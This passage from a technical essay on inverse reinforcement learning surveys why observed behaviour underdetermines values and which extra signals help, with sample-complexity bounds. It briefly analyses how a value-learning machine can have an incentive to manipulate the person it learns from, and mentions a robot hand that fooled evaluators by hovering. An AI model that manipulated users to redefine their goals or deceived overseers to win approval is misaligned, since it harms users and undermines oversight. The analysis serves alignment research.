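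The commenter's objection does show that comparing totals can be misleading. Suppose it takes a billion bits to describe a woman's policy and only a thousand to describe her reward. The policy could then contain nearly all the information about her reward. But if the observer can't rule out the reversed explanation, he is missing one bit, the sign of the reward, and without it he can't tell her best outcome from her worst. Armstrong's argument shows that something is missing whenever more than one explanation fits, but not how much is missing or how much of that concerns her reward rather than her rule.

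### People are not arbitrary agents

Another objection is that real people don't follow reversed decision rules. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the draft made strong claims about human behaviour although no human took part in any task. The reviewer added that existing methods aren't guaranteed to find the true reward either, but they perform well enough and come with some guarantees.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods can work well on many well-specified problems. Christiano likewise thinks that inferring goals works in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. When we see a man drive to his office every morning, we are surely right to think that he wants to get there. But his driving also fits the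 theory that he is desperate to stay away and does everything wrong. We can still reject this theory, but the theorem implies that our reason has to come from what we already believe about people rather than from his driving.

People constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. This gives some reason for optimism, because a machine might be able to use the same assumptions.

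These assumptions are easy to overlook, as Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker game shows. Alice has a full house of kings and tens. Of the 990 hands her opponent Bob could have, only a pair of tens would beat hers, by giving him four of a kind. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, these two motives correspond to rewards that are exact negatives of each other. According to *Poker example*, her behaviour constrains neither her beliefs nor her preferences, "though it does constrain the combination of the two".

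We could watch Alice in other situations to try to settle the question, such as after she catches a glimpse of Bob's cards. If she knows that he has the tens and still calls, most of us would conclude that she doesn't want the money. That conclusion assumes that a person who wants money will fold when she knows she will lose it by calling. This is a very reasonable assumption about human decision rules, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we make so many of these when we interpret other people that we no longer notice them.

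### When the machine can change behaviour

Ordinary assumptions may be less reliable when a machine can influence the person it is learning from. Suppose a website shows a woman a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. The site's software could conclude that she wants the product whenever she has seen the advertisement, or that she never wanted it and the advertisement overrode her preferences. Both explanations fit everything she does, whether or not she sees the advertisement.

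Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may have an incentive to manipulate a person even if it thinks her manipulated behaviour is very unlikely to reveal what she really wants. Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 10 by her ordinary preferences. The machine could instead make her pursue a goal that is very easy to satisfy, which would be worth 9 by her ordinary preferences but 200 if the new goal counted as what she really wanted. If the machine gives that interpretation a probability of only 1 per cent, manipulation has an expected value of 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than the 10 from leaving her alone. Because the machine chooses the new goal, it can look for one with a very large value.

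*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) warns that systems trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. It adds that even a system that learns the values correctly will also learn about the irrationalities, and could use that knowledge to exploit people.

### Looking inside the person

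The theorem concerns an observer who sees only what a person does. An observer who could also see how people reach their decisions might be able to distinguish two people who always behave the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call in this hand, but we would say that Alice is playing for money if she runs the first and acting out of love for Bob if she runs the second.

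That reading depends on what the quantities in the programs mean. If the estimate based on Bob's behaviour goes up when he looks confident, it might measure how good his hand is. But if Alice considers him a skilled bluffer, the same number might measure how bad his hand is. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests looking at how the estimate changes over time. If Alice corrects it in the right direction each time Bob reveals his cards, it is more plausibly an estimate of his hand.

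The post also describes a harder case from the word game Codenames. Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice choose the word "dolphin", and she chooses "New York". Her model of how Bob associates words is bad, and it gets worse each time she plays. We couldn't tell from this part of her program alone whether she is trying to win with a terrible model of Bob or to lose with a good one. But if that part belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, it makes more sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

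*Beyond algorithmic equivalence* applies the same approach to anchoring. A man sees a random number n between 0 and 99 and then says how much he would pay for an object. His answer is three-quarters of the object's value to him plus a quarter of n. If its value to him is 40, he offers 30 after seeing a 0 and 50 after seeing an 80. Suppose we could see that his brain works out the value by combining how much he needs the object, how he feels about it, and what similar objects are worth. The formula for his answer is the same whichever of these n enters through. If n enters through his need or through the comparison, its influence looks like an error, because a random number has no bearing on either. If it enters through his feelings, he might enjoy naming a price close to a number he has just seen.

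A commenter objected that differences like these would always show up in behaviour if the observer chose the right inputs. The reply was that this is true for such a simple example, but that finding the differences would be much harder in a messier system. A machine that could analyse every possible situation might learn nothing extra from brain scans, but a real machine might learn a good deal from them.

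Even a perfect scan wouldn't avoid the theorem. According to the same post, the no-free-lunch result still applies if we replace decision rules with algorithms, because someone has to decide which parts of the algorithm represent values and which represent errors. We could treat the influence of n on the man's sense of need as noise. The post proposes a rule like this but calls it "philosophically unsatisfactory", since the only reason for the rule is that it gives the right answer in this one case.

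A sequel, also called *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, considers how the man models himself. When he predicts his future offers, he leaves out the number. This suggests that the number's influence is a mistake rather than something he values, but only if we assume that his picture of himself is a good guide to his values. Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to be careful with that assumption too: people have blind spots about their own biases.

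## Which extra signals supply what demonstrations lack

An observer could supplement recordings of a person's behaviour with a hint H, such as a brain scan or a colleague's remark. With unlimited demonstrations and a known decision rule, only the rewards in the identified set remain possible. The hint therefore adds information only if its probability distribution differs between at least two of those rewards. Otherwise I(R;H|D) is zero, however much H would reveal on its own.

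The colleague who knows whether the woman cares about surroundings or length passes this test, but the neighbour who knows which road she prefers does not. The rocket's stated "−1 per turn" barely passes, because it adds almost nothing to what the flights had already shown. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for any two sources of data. If each source distinguishes some rewards that the other can't, the two together leave less ambiguity than either alone. But they found that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity when the environment stays fixed, so an observer could collect several and learn little from the later ones.

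### Knowing what one action is worth

The standard hint in econometrics is the reward for one action in every state. In Rust's study of bus engines, as Kang describes it, that action was replacing the engine, and the model took its cost as given instead of estimating it from Zurcher's choices. In other settings, economists often set the reward for choosing none of the options to zero.

To see why this is enough, recall the formula for a soft-optimal demonstrator's reward:

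r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Only the soft values v, one number per state, are unknown. Suppose the observer learns that some action a\* has reward k(s) in state s. Putting this into the formula and rearranging gives

v(s) = k(s) − log π(a\*|s) + γ E[v(s′)],

where the average is over the states that a\* might lead to. There is one such equation for each state and one unknown for each state. Kang proves that the equations have exactly one solution. If we guess v, calculate the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess, the largest error shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time. The observer can then put v back into the first formula to get the rewards for all the other actions.

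Suppose the observer learns that staying is worth 0 to the student in both the library and the café. Staying in the library leads back to the library, so v(A) = −log 0.8 + 0.5 v(A), and v(A) = 0.446. The same calculation for the café gives 1.386. The rewards for switching are then −1.856 from the library and 0.470 from the café. With this hint, the observer can identify the reward as (0, −1.856, 0, 0.470), the second in her table.

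Suppose the hint was wrong, and staying in the café is worth 1. The soft value of the café becomes 3.386, and the rewards for switching become −2.856 and 2.470. She would still stay in the library with probability 0.8 and in the café with probability 0.5, so no recording of this behaviour could reveal the mistake. Her reward consists of four numbers, and her policy determines only two of them. The hint supplies the other two, so nothing is left to check it against. The mistake would lead to wrong predictions if her circumstances changed. If building works closed the path from the café, the observer would expect her to set out along it with probability 0.62, but the true probability is 0.81. Longer opening hours would reveal the error, because with a discount factor of 0.9 she would stay in the library with probability 0.44, not the 0.70 he expects.

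Kang calls this assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent. But setting the reward for staying to 0 in both places implies that the student likes staying in them equally, which may be false.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the observer doesn't need to know the reward for any single action. An average over the actions in each state is enough, provided that he knows the weights. If the student's two options average 0 in each place, with equal weights, her reward is (0.64, −0.64, 0.06, −0.06), which also fits her behaviour. They also prove that comparing the values of policies in the original environment takes no normalisation at all, so for that purpose even a true one adds no information.

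### Comparing afternoons and comparing hours

Many systems learn from comparisons, in which a person watches two recordings and says which is better. In the usual model, she prefers the second to the first with odds of exp(β(G₂ − G₁)), where G₁ and G₂ are the recordings' total discounted rewards and β measures how consistent she is. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited comparisons would reveal under this model.

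Suppose the student compares whole afternoons that all start in the café. Potential shaping changes each afternoon's total by the same amount, which cancels in G₂ − G₁, so her answers can't distinguish between the rewards that her behaviour left open. If she also compares afternoons that start in the café with afternoons that start in the library, the amounts differ and don't cancel, so her answers determine her reward up to a constant.

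Even comparisons from a single starting point can add information if rewards depend on where an action leads. On the slippery floor, a person's steps reveal only the average reward of the three possible landings. Comparing a recording of a direct landing with one of a diagonal landing reveals which she prefers.

Comparisons of short fragments reveal more. Suppose β is 1 and the student compares staying in the café for an hour with staying in the library for an hour. She chooses the café 38 per cent of the time if her reward is the one that favours the library, and half the time if she likes the two equally. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of everything that can happen, including the constant. But some of these comparisons are between an hour and an empty recording, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to prefer an hour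 in the café to nothing.

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes when comparing two recordings can reveal more than one who never does. If one recording is better by 1, the noisy judge prefers it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95 per cent of the time, so how often she prefers it shows how much better it is. A perfect judge prefers the better recording every time, so her answers give only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that the order isn't enough to choose the best policy when outcomes are random, because the planner must weigh a small chance of something bad against a certain inconvenience. They also stress that the noisy judge's advantage depends on her errors having exactly the assumed form and on her repeating each comparison many times.

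Choices between gambles can show how much worse one outcome is than another. A perfect judge could tell the rocket's designer that an acceleration of ±3 is worse than one of ±2, which the pilots' ordinary flights did not show. If she is also indifferent between one ±2 for certain and a 1 per cent chance of one ±3, the penalty for ±3 is 100 times the penalty for ±2. Comparisons of gambles don't fix the unit of the reward, and they can't rule out potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential.

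### Regret

An observer who doesn't know the decision rule needs a signal that separates values from mistakes. Regret is an obvious candidate, because when people say they are sorry about how something turned out, we usually take this as evidence that they wanted something else.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a man receives a sword or a phone as a gift. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. He didn't choose the gift, so receiving it reveals nothing about his preferences. His remark is also an action that could have other motives, since he might just enjoy praising swords. To learn anything about which gift he prefers, an observer needs a normative assumption, for example that expressions of regret reveal what people value. With that assumption, the observer can conclude that the man values the sword more.

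The observer can use the assumption to learn about the man's reward, but it doesn't determine his decision rule. The man might want the sword, wish to hide this, and be so bad at hiding things that he announces it. But suppose he can also influence which gift he gets, and he tries to get the sword. A rule that makes him competent at getting gifts and hopeless at talking about them is more complicated than one that makes him competent at both. The more variations of this choice the observer sees, the more simplicity favours the rule that makes him competent at both. Simplicity alone couldn't separate values from errors, but it becomes useful once the observer has established some of the values from regret.

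Expressions of regret aren't always sincere. The man may praise a phone he dislikes because the aunt who gave it to him is in the room. Someone who expresses regret about every choice gives no information about any of them by doing so. The coffee drinker's behaviour left 1 bit of doubt about whether he likes coffee. A remark that is always accurate would supply the whole bit, one that is accurate 80 per cent of the time would supply 0.28 bits, and one that is accurate half the time would supply none.

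An observer can allow for the ways politeness and embarrassment affect expressed regret, but every exception makes his model more complicated and weakens the argument from simplicity. He can ask people which of their regrets were genuine, but must then assume that their answers are correct. He also needs to weigh regret against other evidence, because a machine that treated regret as the only measure of value could succeed by making people stop expressing it.

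### Scores from someone who misses things

People can only regret or approve of what they think happened. In a 2017 simulation, evaluators watched a video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and the evaluators approved because they thought it had succeeded. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such approval as a response to what the evaluator believed she saw. The approval would then be evidence that she values grasping.

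Each possible outcome is described by a list of features, and the person's reward gives each feature a value. The true worth of an outcome is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present, but her score uses the strengths she believes are present. In one example, Alice scores four children's stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Because the observer knows how she perceives each story, he can solve four equations for the four values: 2 for unusual story structure, 1 for scariness, −1 for moral lessons and −2 for rule-breaking.

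Another example concerns a programmer who scores blocks of code. Suppose she values security vulnerabilities at −10, syntax errors at −3, simplicity at 1 and validity at 2. One valid block contains a vulnerability that she overlooks, so she scores it 2. The observer has already learned from three other blocks that she values validity at 2. If he thinks she notices everything, he will wrongly conclude that she values vulnerabilities at 0. If he knows she missed this one, he will avoid that mistake but learn nothing about how she values vulnerabilities, so a reward that favours them will still fit all her scores.

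If she then finds a vulnerability in a fifth block, which is otherwise the same, she gives it −8. The observer can now infer that a vulnerability is worth −10. She still hasn't noticed the earlier vulnerability, but this doesn't matter because the observer knows about it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that might occur is a weighted sum of the combinations she perceives in the items. More scores for code in which she notices no vulnerabilities would not help.

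The method requires the observer to know what the evaluator believes about each item. Lang and Forré show that a broader model also works if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

### Decisions under uncertainty

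Some demonstrations need no extra signal because the circumstances in which they are made reveal more. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost she attaches to treating someone who doesn't need it, and 1 − c the cost of not treating someone who does. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and no treatment has an expected cost of q(1 − c). She should therefore treat the patient if q is at least c.

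If tests always gave a certain answer, q would be 0 or 1, and she would treat exactly the patients who needed it, whatever c was. We could not learn how she weighs the two mistakes, however many decisions we observed. When the evidence is mixed, we can infer c from the probability at which she begins to treat patients. If she treats them when the probability is 10 per cent or higher, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

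Laidlaw and Russell prove that log(2/δ)/(pε) decisions are enough to find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability. No method can do better by more than a constant factor.

If the observer knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, he can calculate each probability from those alone, and the same bound applies. If he doesn't know which evidence she uses, he can still find c under an additional technical condition, but he may need about four times as many decisions to halve the error, rather than twice as many.

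These theorems cover single yes-or-no decisions and assume that the doctor minimises expected cost and judges probabilities correctly, given the evidence she uses. Suppose she overestimates every small risk by a factor of two, so she starts treating patients when the true probability of a heart attack reaches 10 per cent, because she thinks it is 20. Her c is then 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who trusts her probabilities will infer nine times, and he can't detect the error from her decisions.

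### A demonstrator who is still learning

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that beginners sometimes reveal more about their preferences than experienced demonstrators do. In their simplest example, one action usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, but the results are swapped with probability ε. If ε is one half, the actions are equivalent, so an experienced person chooses between them at random and her choices don't show which fruit she prefers. A beginner tends to repeat the first action she tried if it gave her the fruit she likes and to switch if it didn't, so her second choice reveals her preference.

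The same effect can distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan simulated an environment with four states, three actions and four such rewards. A demonstrator with a fixed policy gave no information about which reward was true. When the demonstrator was still learning and chose fairly carefully, the observer's probability for the true reward rose from 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within 500 trajectories.

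For example, suppose the student is new to the café, considers only the reward of the current hour, and expects 0 from anything she hasn't tried. She stays for an hour. If that hour turns out to be worth −0.693, as under one of her two possible rewards, she thinks leaving would be better and stays the next time with probability 1/3. If it turns out to be worth 0, as under the other, she stays the next time with probability 1/2. With enough experience, she would stay half the time under either reward.

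The observer has used extra information here, namely that she initially expected 0 from leaving. If she had expected −0.693, she would have stayed with probability 1/2 under the reward that makes staying worth −0.693. Her initial expectation therefore acts like a normalisation, and an observer who is wrong about it can choose the wrong reward.

Giles and Chan also tried a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards. The learner could provide more information than the experienced demonstrator when their choices were very noisy, but the experienced demonstrator provided more when they were more careful. An observer who mistook one kind of demonstrator for the other gave the true reward an average probability barely above the initial 4 per cent after 181 trajectories. An observer who knew that the demonstrator was learning, but was somewhat wrong about how it learned, did much better. All the demonstrators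 were simulated, so the results don't show how closely real learners fit these models.

### A demonstrator who teaches

Because the person and the machine share a goal in cooperative IRL, she may choose an action for what it will teach the machine.

Suppose the woman who walks to work shares a code with the app. Two mornings by the river mean she likes the view, and two through the centre mean she wants speed. River then centre means she wants exercise, and centre then river means she likes the shop windows. Two walks now give the app 2 bits, while a lifetime of ordinary walks would give at most 1. The drawback is that she may have to take the road she likes less on one of the two mornings. Without the code, the app will treat a river walk followed by a centre walk as conflicting evidence and learn nothing.

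People and machines rarely agree on a code in advance, so a teacher has to guess how the machine will interpret her actions, and the machine has to infer what she expects it to learn from them. She can also teach only what she knows about herself. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, a commenter reported that Hadfield-Menell knew a naive version goes wrong when people are irrational, and that he planned to consider hypotheses about a person's reward and psychology together. The machine would then also have to learn the person's decision rule.

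### What each signal adds

The table compares these signals in one environment. For normalisation and comparisons, it assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and that the observer already knows her policy.

| Signal | Ambiguity removed | Ambiguity left | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one action in every state | The missing number for each state | None, for rewards on states and actions | The stated rewards are true |
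| Noisy comparisons of trajectories from one start | How reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes | Potential shaping | Errors depend on differences in total reward in the assumed way |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories from every state | Also the differences in potential between states | A constant | The same |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Also the constant | Rewards for impossible events | The person judges each fragment only by the reward within it |
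| Perfect comparisons | The order of the items | The unit, and often the size of the gaps | The person never makes a mistake |
| Regret | Whether some outcomes were wanted | How strongly, and anything she doesn't comment on | The observer knows when regret is sincere |
| Scores, with a model of beliefs | The values of features she perceives in enough combinations | The values of features she never notices | The observer knows what she believed |
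| Decisions under uncertainty | How she weighs two kinds of mistake | Values that don't affect the decision | The observer knows how she judges probabilities |
| Behaviour while learning | Some differences due to shaping | Depends on what she tries | The observer knows how she learns and what she first expected |
| Deliberate teaching | Whatever she can communicate | Whatever she doesn't know or can't communicate | She and the observer interpret the lesson in the same way |

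### Every hint needs a model

Relying on extra signals leads to a regress. Remarks, scores and comparisons are meant to make up for not knowing how a person turns values into actions, but to interpret them the observer must also know how the person turns values into signals. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, an observer who assumes nothing about how people produce these signals has only recorded more behaviour.

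An observer can easily misinterpret comparisons. Suppose the student compares hours by how good each choice was for someone in that place, rather than by how much reward each hour contains. The natural measure of this is Q(s,a) − v(s), which equals log π(a|s). Her comparisons then depend only on her policy, so they add nothing to unlimited demonstrations. An observer who thinks she is comparing rewards will conclude that she prefers staying in the library to staying in the café by 0.47, even if she likes them equally. His model will still fit both her behaviour and her comparisons perfectly.

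Statements have the same problem. Armstrong describes someone who says she is extremely happy while another person points a gun at her. A sensible model would conclude that she is lying, but a model that assumes people are always rational would conclude that she likes being threatened. Another commenter in that discussion imagined a machine that assigns a 40 per cent probability to a man liking heroin and assumes that what he says about it is right 80 per cent of the time. If he says he likes it, the probability rises to 73 per cent. But if the machine has already given him heroin, he might say this whatever his original preferences were, and the calculation would still give 73 per cent.

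A more detailed model of how people give feedback can help an observer infer their values, but it can also presuppose those values. Lang and Forré note that a model with only one feature, "goodness", can always represent a person's values and her feedback. But the observer could use it only if he already knew how good everything is, which is what he was trying to find out.

The observer therefore has to assume something about how values produce at least one kind of evidence. Extra signals are still useful, because some of these assumptions are much safer than others. It may be easier to predict how a student compares two familiar afternoons than how she plans a year. If the observer can trust her comparisons, he can use them to learn her reward and then study how her behaviour departs from it. He could also start with labels that show which of her choices were mistakes, and use those to interpret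 the other signals.

### When signals share an error

Many signals are most useful when they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each signal about whether the man likes coffee is right with probability 0.8. One signal gives 0.28 bits. If the errors are independent, two signals give 0.46 bits and ten give 0.93. If a single mistake makes all ten wrong together, they still give only 0.28, because the other nine repeat the first.

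Combining signals with independent errors makes the observer surer about a question those signals already address. To reduce the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data, the observer needs signals that distinguish between rewards in the identified set, and repeating a signal that doesn't won't help.

Agreement between two signals is weak evidence that both are right if they might share an error. The programmer who overlooks a vulnerability will score the code too highly, prefer it in comparisons and feel no regret about approving it, all because of the same false belief. Disagreement can be more useful. If the observer thinks staying in the library and staying in the café are equally good, he expects the student to choose each about half the time when she compares them. If she chooses the café 73 per cent of the time, either his normalisation or his model of her comparisons is wrong, though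 he can't tell which from this alone.

To find the programmer's error, the observer needs evidence that doesn't depend on what she noticed when she read the code. If someone later breaks in through the vulnerability and she regrets approving the code, her regret comes from a corrected belief, so it can reveal a value that her earlier scores and comparisons could not.

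## How many demonstrations a hint can save

Other hints, like the neighbour's remark about which road the woman prefers, only let the observer learn sooner what he would have learned from enough recordings. Such a hint is useful only for the recordings it saves, and information theory sets a minimum on how many he still needs.

### The bits behind a correct guess

Suppose an observer must pick the true reward from N equally likely candidates, with a probability of error of at most δ. He starts with log₂ N bits of uncertainty. *Fano's inequality*, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, limits how much of it can remain if his guess is that reliable. Imagine that someone then reveals the answer in two steps. Saying whether his guess was right takes at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, which happens with probability at most δ, naming the true reward takes at most another log₂ N bits. The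 uncertainty that remained was therefore at most 1 + δ log₂ N, so his evidence must have supplied at least

(1 − δ) log₂ N − 1 bits.

Now let D be m demonstrations and H a hint that carries k bits about the reward, so that I(R;H) = k. Together they carry

I(R;D,H) = k + I(R;D|H).

Suppose the hint and the demonstrations have no connection except through the reward. The hint can't then make the demonstrations more informative, so I(R;D|H) is at most I(R;D). If the demonstrations are also independent of one another for a given reward, and each carries at most c bits, I(R;D) is at most mc. The total has to reach the number of bits that Fano's inequality requires, so

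m ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ N − 1 − k) / c.

Suppose there are about a million candidates (N = 2²⁰) and each demonstration provides half a bit. An observer who accepts a 10 per cent chance of error needs 17 bits, which takes at least 17/0.5 = 34 demonstrations without a hint. A 3-bit hint lowers that minimum to 14/0.5 = 28. This calculation is an illustration built from standard inequalities, not a published result about IRL.

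Each bit of information in a hint lowers the minimum number of demonstrations by 1/c, which is two here. A three-bit hint lowers it by six, or 18 per cent, which fits the view that a hint adds little.

The formula can fail if the hint and the demonstrations are connected other than through the reward. For example, k is 0 for the note on whether a faulty recorder had swapped the two roads, so the formula would predict no saving, even though the log is useless without the note.

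### Bits that arrive slowly

The formula gives a minimum, and the real number can be much higher. If the woman takes the road she prefers on three days in four, one walk gives the observer 0.19 bits of information about which road she prefers. He needs 0.71 bits to name the road with 95 per cent reliability, by the exact form of Fano's inequality, so he needs at least four walks. He actually needs nine, because with seven or eight he would still be wrong about 7 per cent of the time. The neighbour's remark saves all nine. Likewise, 34 and 28 are both minimums, so a real learner might save more or fewer than six demonstrations.

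The formula also uses a single value of c, the most information any demonstration can carry, although some facts about a reward show up in behaviour much less often than others. Suppose two rewards lead the woman to make the same choices except when the river path is icy, when one leads her to take the centre street and the other to keep to the river. The observer can't learn which reward she has until he sees her walk on an icy morning. If he initially thinks the two rewards equally likely and the path is icy on one morning in 100, he needs 230 recorded walks to tell them apart with 95 per cent reliability. If it is icy on one morning in 1,000, he needs 2,302. A friend who knows which route she takes on ice could tell him with one bit, and he would then need none of these walks.

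If the path never ices over, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour, so the recordings carry no information about which is true. This means c is zero for this question, and no number of demonstrations can answer it, although one bit from the friend still would.

The claim that a hint adds little information therefore holds when recordings would soon have supplied the same bits. It becomes less accurate as those bits get rarer in the recordings, and it fails when the recordings don't contain them at all. One problem can include both kinds of bits. In the earlier example with 2²⁰ candidate rewards, behaviour sorts them into 1,024 groups and can never supply more than 10 bits. The observer needs 17 bits to name the true reward correctly 90 per cent of the time. A 3-bit hint brings the total to 13 at most, so no number of demonstrations is enough, with or without the hint.

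### What the published bounds count

Researchers have proved bounds for IRL itself, but the bounds differ in what the learner must estimate. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to find one reward that generates the expert's policy. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole identified set for an optimal expert. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, estimate a formula that generates this set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a soft-optimal expert and estimate the expert's weights on known features.

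In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps in the task, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of exceeding it. The entries leave out constant factors, and some also leave out logarithmic factors.

| Work | What the learner estimates | Data | How the bound grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio | One reward that makes the expert's policy the only optimal one | One trajectory, in an environment the learner has to estimate | At least S log S steps, with two actions |
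| Metelli and colleagues | The identified set, with every reward accurate to within ε | Queries to a simulator at any state, action and step | At least T³SA(S + log 1/δ)/ε² queries, or T² in place of T³ if the environment is the same at every step |
| Zhao and colleagues | A formula for the identified set, accurate for the value of the expert's policy | Complete trajectories of the expert | At most T³S log N/ε² trajectories, where N measures how many rewards the formula must cover |
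| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | The weights of d features, and the distribution of trajectories that they lead to | n complete trajectories of the expert, in a known environment | Squared error of order d/n, with no direct dependence on S or A |

Zhao and colleagues point out that finding just one reward that fits would take no data, since the zero reward always fits. Komanduru and Honorio rule out the zero reward by requiring the expert's action to be strictly better than the alternative.

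### Learning where actions lead

Much of the data in these bounds is for learning where actions lead rather than what the expert wants. In Komanduru and Honorio's proof, the expert takes the same action in every state, and this action leads to the same places in every candidate problem. The candidates differ only in where the other action leads, so nobody could tell them apart from a recording of the expert alone. The trajectory therefore has to include the action she never takes.

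The construction starts from points spread around a high-dimensional sphere. Neighbouring points define cones that don't overlap, and each candidate problem has a reward in the middle of its own cone. That reward makes the expert's action optimal in its own problem and in none of the others. In the simplest case there are S candidates, so the learner needs on the order of log S units of information. Each step of the trajectory supplies at most on the order of 1/S, so the learner needs at least on the order of S log S steps. The learner is at least as likely to be wrong as right after a trajectory of up to 47 steps with 100 states, or up to 807 steps with 1,000 states.

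Metelli and colleagues describe this result as a bound on the number of trajectories, but the theorem concerns the length of a single trajectory. In a related version, the bound grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the expert's action is better, so halving the margin quadruples the bound. Komanduru and Honorio compared this version with five existing methods on simulated problems with seven states and seven actions. All five methods failed in more than half of the trials when the amount of data was near or below the bound, and they improved only with much more data. The theorem predicts this, but testing five methods can't confirm a claim about all possible methods.

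Metelli and colleagues go further in their main theorem and assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so they count only queries about the environment. In part of the proof, they slightly alter the probabilities of the many states an action can lead to, which creates on the order of 2^S possible environments. By Fano's inequality, identifying the right one takes about S bits, which is why their bound has an extra S.

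Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the environment is the same at every step, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. To estimate every reward in the identified set to within 0.1, with a failure probability of 1 in 32, the learner needs at least about 11,700 queries. A simple method that samples every state and action equally often is guaranteed to meet this requirement, but the formula for it allows up to about 1.7 billion queries. Apart from logarithmic factors, the two formulas grow in the same way with the size of the problem. They show how the number of queries grows, but are a very poor guide to how many a particular learner needs.

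Learning the expert's policy takes far fewer queries. If she always takes the same action in each state, ten queries are enough, one per state. If she sometimes varies her choice between equally good actions, and takes each of them at least 5 per cent of the time, the learner needs at least about 170. This number does not depend on ε, because the learner only needs to know which actions an optimal expert ever takes, not how often she takes them. The number grows without limit if she may take some optimal actions arbitrarily rarely, which is the same problem as in the icy mornings example.

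A hint about the reward can't replace the queries about the environment. The identified set of rewards depends only on the environment and the expert's policy, so learning that one member is the true reward doesn't change the set. A model of where the actions lead would remove the need for nearly all of the data. The machine in Armstrong's rocket example already has such a model, so we can learn little from these large bounds about whether its stated reward was useful.

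### Shortening the list of candidates

The work by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to the calculation with a k-bit hint. Their formula for the identified set of an optimal expert is

r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − L(s,a).

V(s) is the total reward available from state s onwards, and it can differ from step to step. L(s,a) is what the expert would lose by taking action a in state s. It is zero for the actions she takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. In the similar formula for a soft-optimal demonstrator, the observer can learn how much worse each action is from log π(a|s). An optimal expert never takes a worse action, so the observer cannot learn L for those actions from her behaviour.

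The learner has to estimate from the recordings which actions the expert takes and where actions lead (which determines E[V(s′)]). These estimates must be good enough for every V the learner considers. The more Vs there are, the greater the chance that the estimates are badly wrong for at least one, which the bound accounts for through a factor of log N. If V can be anything, log N is roughly proportional to S, so doubling the number of states quadruples the bound. If the learner has a fixed list of possible Vs, log N is at most the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the number of states only doubles the bound.

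A hint that shortens the list of candidates therefore reduces the number of trajectories. A 3-bit hint cuts the list from 2²⁰ candidates to 2¹⁷, which reduces the logarithm of its length, and with it the main term of the bound, by 15 per cent. This is close to the 18 per cent in the illustration, and both reductions occur because the number of trajectories needed depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the 15 per cent applies only to what this method is guaranteed to need, and another method might need fewer trajectories to begin with.

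Their lower bounds do not rule this out. When V can be anything, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with the number of states only if there are at least as many actions as states, and most problems have far more states than actions. The bounds also differ in how they grow with T.

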